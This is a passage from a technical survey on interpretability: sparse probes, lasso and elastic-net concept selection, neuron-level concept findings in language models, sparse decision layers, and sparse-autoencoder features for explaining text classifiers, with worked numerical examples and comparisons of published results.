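When a probe is trained to imitate a classifier, its weights show which concepts predict the classifier's output, but the classifier may not use those concepts. If grass appears in every photograph of a dog, the probe may give "grass" a nonzero weight even though the grass direction is perpendicular to the classifier's weight vector. For a linear decision layer, one can avoid this by calculating each concept's weight directly as w·vᵢ, as in the first section. Imitation is more useful when non-linear layers lie between the concepts and the output, or when only the outputs are available.

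Locating a concept is even weaker evidence about the output. *The Linear Centroids Hypothesis* (2026) points out that later layers can merge two groups of inputs that are linearly separable at an earlier layer.

### Selecting a few inputs

A k-sparse probe is a linear classifier with at most k non-zero weights. The difficulty is choosing which k inputs to use. There are about 300 trillion ways to choose 5 inputs out of 2,048, so trying them all is impractical.

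*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) compares several shortcuts for fitting sparse probes on language models. The probes' inputs are neurons, which the paper defines as the entries of an activation immediately after a non-linear function has acted on each entry separately. Because the function acts this way, a single neuron is more likely to be interpretable than a single entry elsewhere in the network.

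The simplest shortcut ranks neurons by mean difference. The score of neuron j is

sⱼ = (average of neuron j with the concept) − (average of neuron j without it)

and the probe uses the k neurons with the largest differences. For example, a neuron that averages 3 on French text and 0.5 on other text scores 2.5. Neurons with large values tend to have large differences, so it can help to put them on a common scale first. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) does this by dividing each input by its average value when active, then uses the best one or five inputs to evaluate learned dictionaries.

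Another shortcut trains a probe on all the neurons with a penalty on the absolute values of the weights, then keeps the k neurons with the largest weights. A third, adaptive thresholding, trains a probe, drops the neurons with the smallest weights, and repeats the process on the rest. This gives probes of every size from hundreds of neurons down to one.

Exact search uses an optimisation algorithm that can prove no other set of k neurons gives a lower loss. It is slow, so Gurnee and colleagues ran it on only the 50 neurons with the largest mean differences and capped its running time at one minute, a limit it often reached. Its results are therefore not guaranteed to be the best possible for the whole layer. With every selection method, they then trained an ordinary logistic regression on the chosen neurons.

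They measured success with the F1 score, which combines precision, the share of the probe's positive answers that are right, with recall, the share of true cases it finds:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

These are the averages over models and concepts, using the best layer for each:

| Method | 1 neuron | 4 neurons | 8 neurons | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random neurons | 0.573 | 0.690 | 0.755 | 0.3 |
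| Mean difference | 0.832 | 0.874 | 0.890 | 0.3 |
| Mutual information | 0.831 | 0.869 | 0.886 | 32.2 |
| Penalty on absolute weights | 0.818 | 0.882 | 0.906 | 7.8 |
| Exact search | 0.831 | 0.884 | 0.902 | 53.0 |

For a single neuron, the simplest method does as well as any other. With eight, it does slightly worse, probably because it scores each neuron separately and can select several that carry the same information. Eight random neurons already score 0.755 (first row), so a small probe's high score means little without this comparison.

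### Lasso, elastic net and the regularisation path

SpLiCE used a lasso to choose the few concepts that describe one image. A sparse probe uses the same penalty across a whole dataset, to choose the few concepts that predict a class. The lasso is one case of a more general method called the elastic net, which minimises

(1/2N) Σₙ(yₙ − w·xₙ − b)² + λ[α(|w₁| + … + |wₖ|) + ½(1 − α)(w₁² + … + wₖ²)]

Here xₙ contains the concept strengths for example n, yₙ is the value to predict, and the sum Σₙ runs over all N examples. The strengths of each concept are first rescaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, since otherwise the penalty would favour concepts with large values, which need only small weights. For class labels, the logistic regression loss usually replaces the squared error.

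The parameter λ sets the strength of the penalty, and α sets the mix of L1 and L2 penalties. The method is the lasso when α = 1 and ridge regression when α = 0. Ridge regression shrinks weights but rarely makes any exactly zero. Some papers, including *Genomic selection using regularized linear regression models*, define α the other way round, so it helps to check a paper's definition before copying its settings.

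An example with one concept shows why the lasso produces zeros and ridge regression does not. Suppose the concept's covariance with the target is 0.5, which is also its weight without a penalty. With λ = 0.2, the lasso subtracts 0.2 and gives a weight of 0.3, while ridge regression divides by 1.2 and gives 0.42. If the covariance is 0.1, the lasso gives exactly 0 and ridge regression gives 0.08. The lasso therefore removes weak concepts, but it also shrinks the ones it keeps, as in SpLiCE. The usual remedy is to refit the probe on the selected concepts with little or no penalty.

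A regularisation path is the series of probes one gets by gradually lowering λ. It starts at

λₘₐₓ = (largest value of |Σₙxₙⱼyₙ| over all concepts j) / (αN)

where every weight is zero. Suppose that two uncorrelated concepts have covariances of 0.5 and 0.3 with the target, and α = 1. Above λ = 0.5, both weights are zero. Between 0.5 and 0.3, only the first concept has a weight, and below 0.3 both do. Wong and colleagues used 100 values of λ, each about 7% smaller than the one before, and started each fit from the previous solution to save time. They also wrote a faster solver, which fitted a path for 50,000 images in 33 minutes, compared with almost 13 hours for the standard software. A path for the whole of ImageNet took about six hours on one graphics processor.

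The order in which inputs enter the path gives a rough ranking of their usefulness. In Wong and colleagues' examples, the inputs that entered early were also more clearly related to the class. The ranking is much less reliable when the inputs are correlated.

### Choosing how many concepts to keep

A shorter explanation usually means a less accurate probe, so no formula gives the right number of concepts. The standard approach is to compare the probes on validation data not used to fit them. Wong and colleagues set aside a tenth of the training data for this and chose the sparsest layer whose accuracy was at most 5% below the best. They describe this threshold as illustrative.

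Baker (2026), in *ESSI*, applied a similar rule to an image generator. The method ranks learned features by how specific they are to a concept, then searches for the smallest number of features that gives a probe 95% of the accuracy of a probe using all of them. It uses binary search to save time, which assumes that accuracy never falls as features are added, so Baker records every value the search tries. The probe classifies small patches of images, and all the patches from one image go into either the training data or the validation data. Otherwise, the probe could score well by recognising images from its training data.

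A rule based on accuracy can fail for rare concepts. If a concept is present in 10% of patches, always answering "absent" is right 90% of the time. If the full probe is 94% accurate and a sparse probe must keep 95% of that accuracy, the threshold is 89.3%, so a probe that never detects the concept would pass. Using balanced data or the F1 score avoids this.

One can also choose the penalty that selects inputs most consistently. Blicharz and Grunwald (2026) did this in *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT*, requiring at least 50 inputs per fit so that an extremely short list could not be chosen. Consistency is a sensible criterion for an explanation, since readers will draw conclusions from which inputs are listed. Whichever criterion is used, the final accuracy should be measured on a third set of data, because the chosen probe's validation score is likely to be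 slightly too high.

The mixture α is harder to choose. According to *eNetXplorer*, which describes a software package for biologists, researchers usually choose λ by predictive performance but often choose α more subjectively.

### Why the lasso picks arbitrarily among correlated concepts

If the concepts "grass" and "lawn" have identical strengths in every image, the probe's output depends only on the sum of their weights. The weights (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.5, 0.5) give the same predictions and the same lasso penalty of 1, so the lasso objective is the same for all three. The elastic net also penalises the sum of the squared weights, which is 1 for the first two options and 0.5 for the third, so it divides the weight equally.

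Concepts in real data are rarely identical, but when two are highly correlated, small sampling differences can decide which one the lasso keeps. Suppose "grass" and "lawn" have a correlation of 0.95, and their covariances with the class are 0.50 and 0.48. With λ = 0.3, the lasso gives "grass" a weight of 0.2. The residual then has a covariance of 0.48 − 0.95 × 0.2 = 0.29 with "lawn", which is below 0.3, so "lawn" gets zero. If the two covariances were swapped in another sample, "lawn" would get 0.2 and "grass" would get zero, so the explanation would be completely different even though the predictions would be almost the same.

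With the same λ and α = 0.5, the elastic net gives weights of 0.21 and 0.11. In the other sample it gives 0.11 and 0.21, so both concepts keep nonzero weights either way. With α = 0.99, which Wong and colleagues used when they timed their solver, the weight on "lawn" is zero again. An elastic net therefore doesn't guarantee that correlated concepts will all keep nonzero weights, because the squared part of the penalty may be too weak.

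Keeping correlated concepts together also has a drawback. *When are novel methods for analyzing complex chemical mixtures in epidemiology beneficial?* notes that the elastic net groups inputs by their correlations with each other, not by their relation to the outcome. If photographs of dogs usually contain both a leash and a pavement, "pavement" may get a weight because it accompanies "leash". Neither the method nor an analyst can determine from these photographs alone which of them matters. Separating them requires images with only one of them, or an intervention.

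### What repeated fits reveal

A single fit does not show whether its selection of inputs was arbitrary. The simplest check is to fit the probe many times on different parts of the data and count how often each input gets a non-zero weight.

Blicharz and Grunwald fitted lasso-type probes to distinguish human writing from text written by a language model, with a separate task for each of six text generators. The inputs were 9,216 entries from the activations of BERT, a text encoder from 2018. For each task, they fitted the probe 15 times, using five divisions of the data with three random seeds each, and called an entry stable if at least 12 of the fits selected it.

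Between 91 and 146 entries were selected at least once, depending on the generator, but only 45 to 62 were stable. The overlap between two selections, measured as the number of entries in both divided by the number in either, averaged between 0.67 and 0.76. For text from GPT-4, this means two fits with about 74 entries each typically had about 64 in common.

That is far more than chance, but it probably overstates how stable the selection would be on new data, because any two fits in this design share roughly 75% to 80% of their training examples. Fitting the probe on separate samples would be a harder test of stability.

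Correlated concepts can also make the count misleading. If "grass" appears in half the fits and "lawn" in the other half, neither is stable by the 12-out-of-15 rule, even though every fit contains one of them. It is better to group highly correlated concepts first and count how often each group appears.

Repeating the fit does not reveal inputs that the penalty leaves out every time because other inputs carry the same information. A probe restricted to the stable entries identified generated text with 86.5% to 97.2% accuracy, compared with 90.5% to 98.8% for a probe that used all 9,216. The remaining entries evidently contained nearly all the same information. When Blicharz and Grunwald replaced the stable entries with their average values, the full probe's accuracy fell by at most 0.11 percentage points for five of the six generators and by 1.06 points for the other. Gurnee and colleagues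 recommend finding such duplicates by removing the selected inputs, fitting again, and repeating.

### Which neurons carry a concept

Gurnee and colleagues used sparse probes to study how language models distribute concepts across neurons. They tested more than 100 concepts in seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The concepts included the language of a text, the programming language of a file, parts of speech, compound words, and facts about people, such as their occupation. These models were small even for 2023, so the results are mainly of historical interest, but the method is still in use.

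In early layers, concepts were often spread over several neurons that each responded to many unrelated things, an arrangement called superposition. One test used 21 compound words, such as "social security", whose meaning differs from that of their parts. To check that a probe detected the combination, Gurnee and colleagues compared each compound with phrases that contained only one of its two words. Many individual neurons distinguished the two almost perfectly, but on a wider range of text they also responded to many other phrases. Adding the activations of three such neurons separated "social security" from nearly everything else, because the three had different unrelated triggers. The researchers believed this was the first example of superposition found among the neurons of a full-scale language model.

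In middle layers, some concepts seemed to have their own neuron, including French text, Go code, and American patent documents. The Go neuron was active at the word "return" only in Go code, although many programming languages use that word. Setting the French neuron to zero in the smallest model raised its prediction loss on French text by 8% and barely affected other text. In the largest model, removing one such neuron raised the loss by only 0.2%, so a neuron can be an excellent indicator of a concept and still have little effect on the model's predictions.

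Larger models needed fewer neurons per concept on average. The number fell for programming languages and facts but hardly changed for parts of speech and compound words. For some concepts, it may even rise as models grow. For example, a small model might have one neuron for words in capital letters, while a larger one has separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in code, and shouting.

The number of neurons a probe needs is hard to interpret. If one neuron is a poor indicator of "athlete" but five together are a good one, the model may store the concept in superposition, or it may have one neuron each for football, baseball, basketball, ice hockey and American football. Checking when the neurons are active can distinguish these cases, because in the second case only one neuron responds to each athlete. The cases are harder to distinguish for a combination such as "living female football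 player", which a model could represent with three neurons that are active together.

Precision and recall help show how a neuron differs from the labelled concept. High recall with low precision suggests that the neuron represents something broader, or several unrelated things. Low recall with high precision suggests something narrower, such as French nouns instead of all French words. Both measures depend on the examples used. A neuron for the titles of scientific papers had an F1 score above 0.95, yet titles accounted for less than half of its activity in ordinary text. The rest came from section headings, which are too rare to affect the score when the examples without the concept are random words.

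Some concepts did not have a sparse representation. The probes needed about 1,024 neurons to detect false completions of factual statements with 90% accuracy, and Gurnee and colleagues suspect that even these probes detected unexpected words rather than falsehood. This is compatible with the truth directions that Marks and Tegmark found, because a direction can be spread across many neurons.

Newer results support using single neurons. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) ran sparse probes on 113 tasks in Llama, Gemma and Qwen models. It compared neurons with features from transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but are trained to reproduce a layer's output from its input. Neurons did at least as well as transcoder features for every model and probe size tested. In Llama 3.1 8B, the best single neuron beat the best single transcoder feature on 79 tasks, lost on 15 and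 tied on 19.

### Sparse decision layers

Wong and colleagues used the elastic net to fit the sparse decision layers mentioned in the first section, for both text and image classifiers. On ImageNet, the sparse layer with 20 to 30 entries per class was 72.2% accurate, compared with 74.0% for the original layer.

The highest-weighted entries summarised the sparse layers much better than the dense ones. The table gives the accuracy with all the entries, with only the top k per class, and with only the rest:

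| Task | k | Dense, all | Dense, top k | Dense, rest | Sparse, all | Sparse, top k | Sparse, rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 10 | 74.0% | 58.5% | 55.2% | 72.2% | 69.8% | 10.8% |
| ImageNet, robust network | 10 | 61.2% | 29.0% | 34.7% | 60.0% | 45.8% | 19.8% |
| Ten kinds of place | 10 | 83.3% | 83.6% | 81.2% | 77.4% | 77.4% | 10.0% |
| Sentiment of film reviews | 5 | 91.5% | 53.1% | 91.3% | 90.4% | 90.4% | 50.9% |

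The difference between the dense and sparse layers is clearest in the sentiment classifier. Used alone, the dense layer's five highest-weighted entries did little better than guessing, which gives about 50% accuracy, and removing them barely changed accuracy. The sparse layer's accuracy came entirely from five entries. Sparsity lowered accuracy more on the ten kinds of place, by six percentage points.

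Wong and colleagues also tested whether people could predict a network's behaviour from its decision layer. Participants saw five entries that the layer used for a class, along with their weights, but not the name of the class. Each entry was shown as a computer-generated image that activates it strongly. Participants then chose which of three photographs the network would give the highest probability of belonging to the class. They were right 63% of the time with the sparse layer and 36% with the dense one, compared with 33% for guessing.

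This experiment used a robust network, trained to resist small changes designed to fool it, instead of the one with 72.2% accuracy, because robust networks produce clearer images for each entry. Its sparse version was 57.7% accurate and used about 39 entries per class. The result could partly reflect that five entries are a larger share of a sparse layer's evidence, but this is also the practical advantage of having few entries. Participants did better than chance even when the right answer was a photograph of something other than the class, choosing it 57% of the time with the sparse layer, so they were evidently not just guessing the class name and looking for a matching object.

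These numbers show that the sparse classifier is easier to understand, but not whether it explains the dense one. In one experiment, Wong and colleagues used the sparse sentiment layer to choose word substitutions that should turn a positive review negative. The edits changed the sparse classifier's answer 73% of the time and the dense classifier's answer 52% of the time, so the explanation partly carried over. The section "Checking by intervention that the classifier uses the concepts" describes a similar partial transfer, in which a sparse layer exposed a bias in a filter for toxic comments.

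ResNet-50 and BERT are old models now, and later methods lose less accuracy when they make the weights sparse. *Enhancing Uncertainty Estimation and Interpretability via Bayesian Non-negative Decision Layer* (2025) reports 75.7% accuracy on ImageNet with only 0.24% of the weights non-zero. For an activation with 2,048 entries, that is about five non-zero weights per class.

*QPM* (Norrenbrock, Kaiser and colleagues, 2025) gives each class a fixed number of features, typically five, each with a weight of exactly 1. For a dataset of 200 bird species, the method selects 50 of ResNet-50's 2,048 features and assigns five to each species. It makes both choices together by solving an optimisation problem that rewards features correlated with their classes and penalises features that resemble one another. It then retrains the feature extractor to suit the assignment. Retraining improves accuracy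 but produces a different network, which cannot be used to explain the original.

Even in a short list of inputs, a single input can have more than one meaning. In *MonoQPM*, Norrenbrock, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) trained the same kind of model on a mixture of birds and cars and found features that responded to both. They split these features by grouping the patterns of activity inside the network, and every resulting part was either a bird concept or a car concept. On ImageNet, splitting features also let the model list a third fewer classes while still including the right one 88% of the time.

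### Reading the weights

Suppose that a sparse classifier has three concepts and two classes, "wolf" and "husky", and that both constants are zero. A photograph shows a husky with a collar standing on snow:

| Concept | Strength | Weight for wolf | Weight for husky | Contribution to wolf | Contribution to husky | Husky minus wolf |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fur | 2 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 1.6 | 1.4 | −0.2 |
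| Snow | 1 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 | −0.6 |
| Collar | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | +0.9 |
| Total | | | | 2.2 | 2.3 | +0.1 |

The classifier predicts "husky" by a margin of 0.1, which the softmax turns into a probability of 52.5%. Fur makes the largest contribution to both logits, so a chart of the contributions to "husky" would put it first. But fur favours "wolf" over "husky", by only 0.2. The collar decides the classification, because without it the logits would be 2.2 for "wolf" and 1.4 for "husky". Without the fur, they would be 0.6 and 0.9, and "husky" would win by a larger margin of 0.3.

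To explain why one class beat another, one should therefore use the difference between their weights. For classes A and B, the contribution of concept i to the margin is

cᵢ(wᵢᴬ − wᵢᴮ)

The explanation depends on which class "husky" is compared with. The collar explains why the probe scores "husky" above "wolf". But if a third class, "car", has a weight of zero for all three concepts, fur contributes the most to the margin between "husky" and "car", at 1.4. The runner-up is usually the most informative comparison, because it shows what would have to change for the probe to give a different answer.

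Differences are also preferable for a mathematical reason: adding the same number to every logit does not change the softmax probabilities. Subtracting 0.7 from the fur weight of every class would leave all the probabilities unchanged, but the contribution of fur to "husky" would fall from 1.4 to zero. The size of a contribution to a single logit therefore depends partly on which of these equivalent sets of weights the classifier uses, while contributions to a margin are the same for all of them.

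A concept's contribution to a margin still depends on which strength counts as zero. Fur contributes −0.2 compared with a photograph that has none. If the average strength of fur in the dataset is 2, the same as in this photograph, fur contributes nothing compared with a typical image. Elastic net software often subtracts each concept's average strength before fitting, so its contributions are relative to a typical image. It also divides by the concept's standard deviation, so an analyst must divide each weight by that standard deviation before multiplying it by the original strength.

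A negative weight may be evidence against a class, or it may correct for something mixed into another concept, as with the probes for true statements. For example, if the measured strength of "collar" rises whenever there is a leash, a probe for huskies may give "leash" a negative weight to remove this error, even if a leash isn't evidence against "husky". Such weights are hard to recognise from a chart, but removing the concept they correct often changes their sign.

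Sparsity makes this practical because a person can inspect a few differences but not hundreds. *CI-CBM* (2026) compared sparse and dense layers on top of named concepts. In an image that the dense layer classified correctly, the highest-ranked concepts each contributed little, and all the others combined contributed more. The sparse layer was also slightly more accurate in this comparison. QPM goes further and makes differences between classes visible without arithmetic. Its "Rottweiler" and "Doberman" classes differ only in the feature that responds to the head, so only the head can affect the margin between them.

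The number of non-zero weights can overstate how complicated a single decision is. *ConceptTree* (2026) compared a decision tree with a sparse linear classifier for choosing a robot's next action, and concluded that the tree was easier to interpret. But it counted only the concepts the tree used in each decision, while counting all of the linear classifier's non-zero weights, about 15 to 17 for each action. A concept with a strength of zero contributes nothing, however large its weight, so a fair comparison would count only the concepts that contribute to the linear classifier's margin in each decision.

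## Explaining text classifications with learned features

Sparse autoencoders supply concepts for texts without anyone having to list them first. A sparse probe on these learned features can show, for example, that a detector of AI-written text relies on the text's final punctuation mark. Such probes rarely classify better than ordinary linear probes on the same activations, and the studies that found an advantage often gave the ordinary probes less information. The features also divide concepts in unexpected ways, receive wrong names, and often fail to reappear when the autoencoder is retrained.

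### From a text to a list of weighted features

The usual procedure has seven steps:

1. Run a language model on each text and record the activation of every token at one layer.
2. Encode each activation with a sparse autoencoder, which gives the strength of every learned feature at every token.
3. Pool the strengths, which means combining them into one number per feature for the whole text.
4. Keep the k features whose average strengths differ most between the classes.
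5. Fit a sparse probe on those features, usually logistic regression with a lasso penalty.
6. Show a language model the texts that activate each remaining feature most, and ask it for a name.
7. Test the names on new texts.

Step 4 narrows the choice because a dictionary may have a million entries while the dataset has only a thousand texts. As with neurons, this ranking favours inputs with large values. A feature that averages 50 in one class and 45 in the other ranks above one that averages 2 and 0, although the second may separate the classes perfectly. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (Tyagi and Heimersheim, 2026) notes that rescaling the features before ranking matters most when k is small.

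In step 7, the name is treated as a prediction of which texts will activate the feature. To test the name "basketball", one would collect new texts about basketball and some near misses, such as texts about volleyball or courts of law. Lamsiyah and colleagues also recommend checking whether the name fits unrelated features equally well, since a name like "technical terms" could apply to hundreds of them.

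### What pooling changes

Suppose a feature for insults has strengths of 0, 6, 0 and 0 at the four tokens of a short message. Its last-token value is 0, its mean is 1.5 and its maximum is 6. In a message of 600 tokens with one insult, the mean would fall to 0.01 while the maximum stayed at 6. However, the maximum can't be used to tell one insult from twenty, and a longer text has more chances to activate a feature by accident.

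The last token is a reasonable choice because a language model processes text from left to right, so the activation there can contain information about everything before it. But the model uses that activation mainly to predict the next token, so the activation may lack information about an insult 300 words earlier if the insult doesn't help with the prediction.

Attention pooling learns which tokens to use. It has two weight vectors, q and v, and computes

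score = a₁(v·h₁) + a₂(v·h₂) + … + aₙ(v·hₙ)

where hₜ is the activation at token t and the numbers aₜ come from applying a softmax to the dot products q·hₜ. The vector q determines how much each token counts, and v determines what it counts towards. Each term is one token's contribution to the score. The classifier as a whole is not linear, since the weights aₜ depend on the text.

Taking the maximum across tokens makes sense for features but not for the entries of a raw activation, which usually have no meaning of their own. If two tokens have the activations (1, 0) and (0, 1), the maximum of each entry gives (1, 1). A probe with the weights (1, 1) gives this combination a score of 2, although each token scores only 1. With averages, the score stays at 1, because a linear probe gives the same result whether one averages the activations or the tokens' scores. *Building Production-Ready Probes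 For Gemini* (2026) defines its simplest probe as the average of the tokens' scores.

### A test on 113 datasets

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested whether learned features improve classification. They collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as recognising front-page headlines, spam, ungrammatical sentences and the names of basketball players. Most of their experiments used layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, and they repeated the main ones on Llama-3.1-8B. The feature probes used 16 or 128 features from public dictionaries with up to a million entries.

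The five baselines, all trained on the raw activations, were logistic regression, logistic regression on the main directions of variation, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees, and a small neural network. The performance measure was AUC, the chance that a classifier scores a random positive text higher than a random negative one (0.5 for random guessing).

Kantamneni and colleagues simulated an analyst who tries every available method and picks the one with the best validation score. They recorded the test score of that pick with only the baselines available, and again with the feature probes added. The difference measures how much the feature probes help someone who already has the baselines. Comparing the best of many feature probes with the baselines on the test data would have favoured the features, because with enough attempts one of them will do well by luck.

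With up to 1,024 training texts and balanced classes, this analyst picked a feature probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test score fell slightly. Ready-made concepts should help most when the data are poor, so the researchers also tried training sets of as few as two texts and, separately, varied the share of positive texts from 5% to 95%. Feature probes produced no average gain in either case.

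Two further experiments compared a feature probe directly with logistic regression, because the validation data no longer resembled the test data. In one, up to half of the training texts had the wrong label. The other used eight datasets with altered test texts, such as translations or texts with cartoon characters in place of historical figures. On average, the feature probes did worse than logistic regression in both experiments.

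All these probes used only the last token, and feature probes won on 2.2% of datasets. In a comparison on 60 datasets, Kantamneni and colleagues took each feature's maximum over the text. This raised the win rate to 19.6%, but the baselines still used only the last token. They then added attention-pooled probes on the raw activations and allowed either pooling or the last token for both the feature probes and the baselines, and the win rate fell to 8.7%. These percentages equal 1, 9 and 4 wins out of 46, so each probably depends on a few datasets.

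Three of the tasks show how much the best form of pooling depends on the question:

| Task | Activation, last token | Features, last token | Features, maximum | Activation, attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 0.722 | 0.674 | 0.788 | 0.812 |
| Place names in Manhattan | 0.780 | 0.745 | 0.805 | 0.872 |
| Right answers about everyday physics | 0.885 | 0.854 | 0.790 | 0.903 |

For hate speech, the last column shows that most or all of the improvement from the first column to the third comes from looking at the whole text rather than from the features. For the physics questions, the features do worse when the maximum is taken, perhaps because correctness depends on how the words fit together rather than on any single word.

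### What the features revealed

One of the tasks was to detect the phrase "living room" in English sentences. The best feature, which activates on mentions of living rooms, had an AUC of 0.99 on its own. Its AUC fell to 0.64 on French translations of the sentences. When Kantamneni and colleagues translated the phrase into 15 languages, the feature was most active on the English version and did not respond to the French one. That description was accurate for English, but the feature represented an English phrase rather than the idea of a living room.

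They also tried to repair probes for altered texts by asking a language model to rank eight features by the relevance of their names, then dropping the least relevant. This helped slightly on two of three tasks and not on the third. For "living room", the feature ranked last, whose name suggested laboratory equipment, was the best of the eight on the French sentences.

A second task was to distinguish human writing from text by GPT-3.5. One feature scored 0.82, although it was active mainly on full stops and other punctuation. The researchers looked at the last token of each text and found that the AI texts more often ended in a full stop and the human texts in a space. A probe using this feature would fail if someone trimmed the trailing spaces. The ordinary probe had the same fault, as it too responded most strongly to punctuation when the researchers ran it over about 2.5 million tokens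 of unrelated text.

The features also helped find wrong labels. In a standard collection of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, one feature repeatedly conflicted with the labels, and many of the sentences where it did, such as "He will can go", were plainly ungrammatical. A vote among three language models differed from a quarter of the labels. Logistic regression could also find such errors, but where the vote and the labels differed, the single feature matched the vote much more often than logistic regression did.

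### Why other studies found an advantage

Two favourable results seem to conflict with these. In *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers* (2024), Bricken, Marcus and colleagues trained probes to separate harmful from harmless prompts about biological weapons. With maximum pooling, probes on features did as well as probes on raw activations, or slightly better, on machine-written test prompts. The gap was largest on prompts translated into other languages or encoded as strings of characters, where the AUC was 0.96 for features and 0.90 for activations. On prompts written by people, raw activations were slightly better in the larger model. Bricken and colleagues presented these results as preliminary.

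Gallifant et al. (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, found that how features were pooled over a text strongly affected results. They summed each feature's strengths over the text and replaced the sum with 1 if it exceeded a threshold and 0 otherwise. They report that these yes-or-no features beat both probes on raw activations and simple word counts in most of their tasks.

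The baselines explain at least part of the disagreement. Gallifant et al. compared features from the whole text with activations from the last token, the same mismatch that produced the 19.6%. Bricken et al. did pool the raw activations, but they took the maximum of each entry, which worked poorly in experiments by Kantamneni et al.

Other differences between the studies could also matter. Bricken and colleagues studied a single subject and trained their autoencoders on extra biology texts, while Kantamneni and colleagues used general-purpose dictionaries on many subjects. Gallifant et al. gave their probes the whole dictionary instead of 128 preselected features. Kantamneni and colleagues tried binary features and found them worse, but this was not an exact replication because they kept the preselection and took maxima instead of sums. Lamsiyah and colleagues conclude that the baseline has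 been shown to matter, but that attributing the whole disagreement to it would require an experiment with the same model, data, feature selection and classifier.

The results on translation are harder to reconcile, since features did better than activations in one study and failed in French in the other. One explanation, which nobody has tested, is that the probes used different kinds of features. A dictionary can contain both English-only features and features that work in many languages. If an English-only feature already separates the training texts perfectly, as it did for "living room", no other feature can improve a sparse probe's accuracy on those texts. Harmful intent has no fixed phrase, so a probe for it may have needed more general features.

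Bricken and colleagues also found that their probe treated requests for academic formatting as a sign of harmlessness, because most training prompts with such requests happened to be harmless. Removing the feature for these requests and retraining made the probe worse on several machine-written test sets, which shared the pattern, but made no difference on the human-written one. Testing only on data from the same source as the training data would have hidden the problem.

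They also found that a probe trained only on the reconstruction error classified prompts about as well as one trained on the features, so the features may not give a complete explanation. They suspect that the autoencoder's penalty makes every feature's strength slightly too small, which leaves some of each feature in the error.

### Explaining a classifier that already exists

The probes described so far learned from true labels, so their weights explain the probes themselves. *Unveiling Decision-Making in LLMs for Text Classification* (Le Bail, Dentan et al., 2025) presents ClassifSAE, which learns from the predictions of an existing classifier. It trains a sparse autoencoder on the classifier's activations for 10,000 to 100,000 texts from the task, taken at the token where the model gathers information about the whole text. At the same time, it trains a small second classifier to reproduce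 the original predictions from a subset of the autoencoder's features. This pushes information relevant to the decision into that subset, while the other features handle the rest of the reconstruction. A penalty discourages any feature from being active in more than 10% of texts.

Le Bail and colleagues compared ClassifSAE with an ordinary sparse autoencoder and three older methods on seven language models and four tasks, with 20 concepts each. These are the averages for GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters:

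| Method | Predictions preserved | Predictions changed by deleting a concept | Texts in which a concept is active | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent component analysis | 99.5% | 3.1% | 100% | 0.01 |
| ConceptSHAP | 96.1% | 2.9% | 32% | 0.26 |
| HI-Concept | 99.4% | 26.2% | 59% | 0.06 |
| Ordinary autoencoder | 94.5% | 9.0% | 35% | 0.15 |
| ClassifSAE | 97.1% | 12.0% | 10% | 0.47 |

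The second column shows how often the prediction stayed the same when the reconstruction replaced the activation. The third column includes only texts in which the deleted concept was active. Coherence measures how similar these texts are to each other according to a separate text encoder, adjusted for how similar texts in the dataset are in general. HI-Concept, which trains its concepts to influence the output, had the largest effect in six of the seven models, but its concepts were active in most texts, and those texts had little in common that a person could name.

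High coherence could have a trivial cause. A concept that only means "the classifier will answer *sports*" would be active in similar texts, and deleting it would change many predictions, but it would not explain them. Le Bail and colleagues show examples of narrower concepts within a class, such as technology companies and cybersecurity, but neither measure in the table would detect concepts that only restate the predicted class.

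*Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini, 2026) presents SAEfarer, a tool that counts a classifier's right and wrong answers on all the texts that activate each feature, without fitting a probe. The user can then rank features to find, for instance, those that occur in science articles that the classifier mistakes for business news. The ranking finds features that accompany an error, whether or not the classifier uses them. It also requires a minimum number of texts per feature, because a feature active in only two texts can easily have an error rate of 100%.

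Five doctoral students who tried the tool for half an hour liked the rankings but complained about the features. Some features had no clear meaning, and others did not respond when the students entered test sentences that should have activated them. The displayed snippets were sometimes too short to show what a feature was responding to, or whether the classifier or the label was wrong.

### Splitting up a dense probe

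One can also train an ordinary probe on the raw activations and explain it afterwards. The formula for concept contributions still applies, with the probe's weight vector as w. This keeps the accuracy of the ordinary probe and shows how much of each score the features fail to explain. It works for the last token and for averages over tokens, but not for maxima, because the maximum strengths of different features may come from different tokens and need not add up to any activation.

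Writing w as a sum of a few feature vectors is less direct, and the coefficients are easy to misread. Suppose "fraud" is v₁ = (1, 0), "banking" is v₂ = (0.8, 0.6) and w is (1, 0). Each unit of "banking" adds w·v₂ = 0.8 to the score, but its coefficient in w = 1v₁ + 0v₂ is 0, which makes it look irrelevant.

Leask and Al Moubayed use activations from actual inputs instead of learned features. They report that a weighted sum of as few as ten activations can replace a probe's weight vector without reducing performance. The score of a new text then depends on its dot products with ten known examples. The method doesn't require a dictionary, but each example contains many concepts, so a reader still has to work out which shared property matters.

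### Splitting, absorption and wrong names

In feature splitting, an autoencoder divides one concept among several features. A larger dictionary might have separate features for basketball, tennis and football where a smaller one has a single feature for sport. A sparse probe for sports articles then needs several features, or it misses some of the articles.

In feature absorption, a general feature stays inactive on some texts it should describe because a more specific feature already includes its meaning. Suppose that (1, 0) represents sport in general and (0, 1) represents what distinguishes basketball from other sports, so a text about basketball is (1, 1). An autoencoder with those two vectors needs two active features to represent the text, with strengths that add up to 2. If it learns (0.71, 0.71) in place of the second vector, it needs only one, with a strength of 1.41. Training for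 sparsity therefore favors a "sport" feature that is active for every sport except basketball. The activation still contains the information about sport, but the explanation for this text will give "sport" a contribution of zero.

More training data does not reliably reduce absorption in sparse autoencoders. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, found that autoencoders trained on 5 to 50 million tokens often had less absorption than those trained on 500 million.

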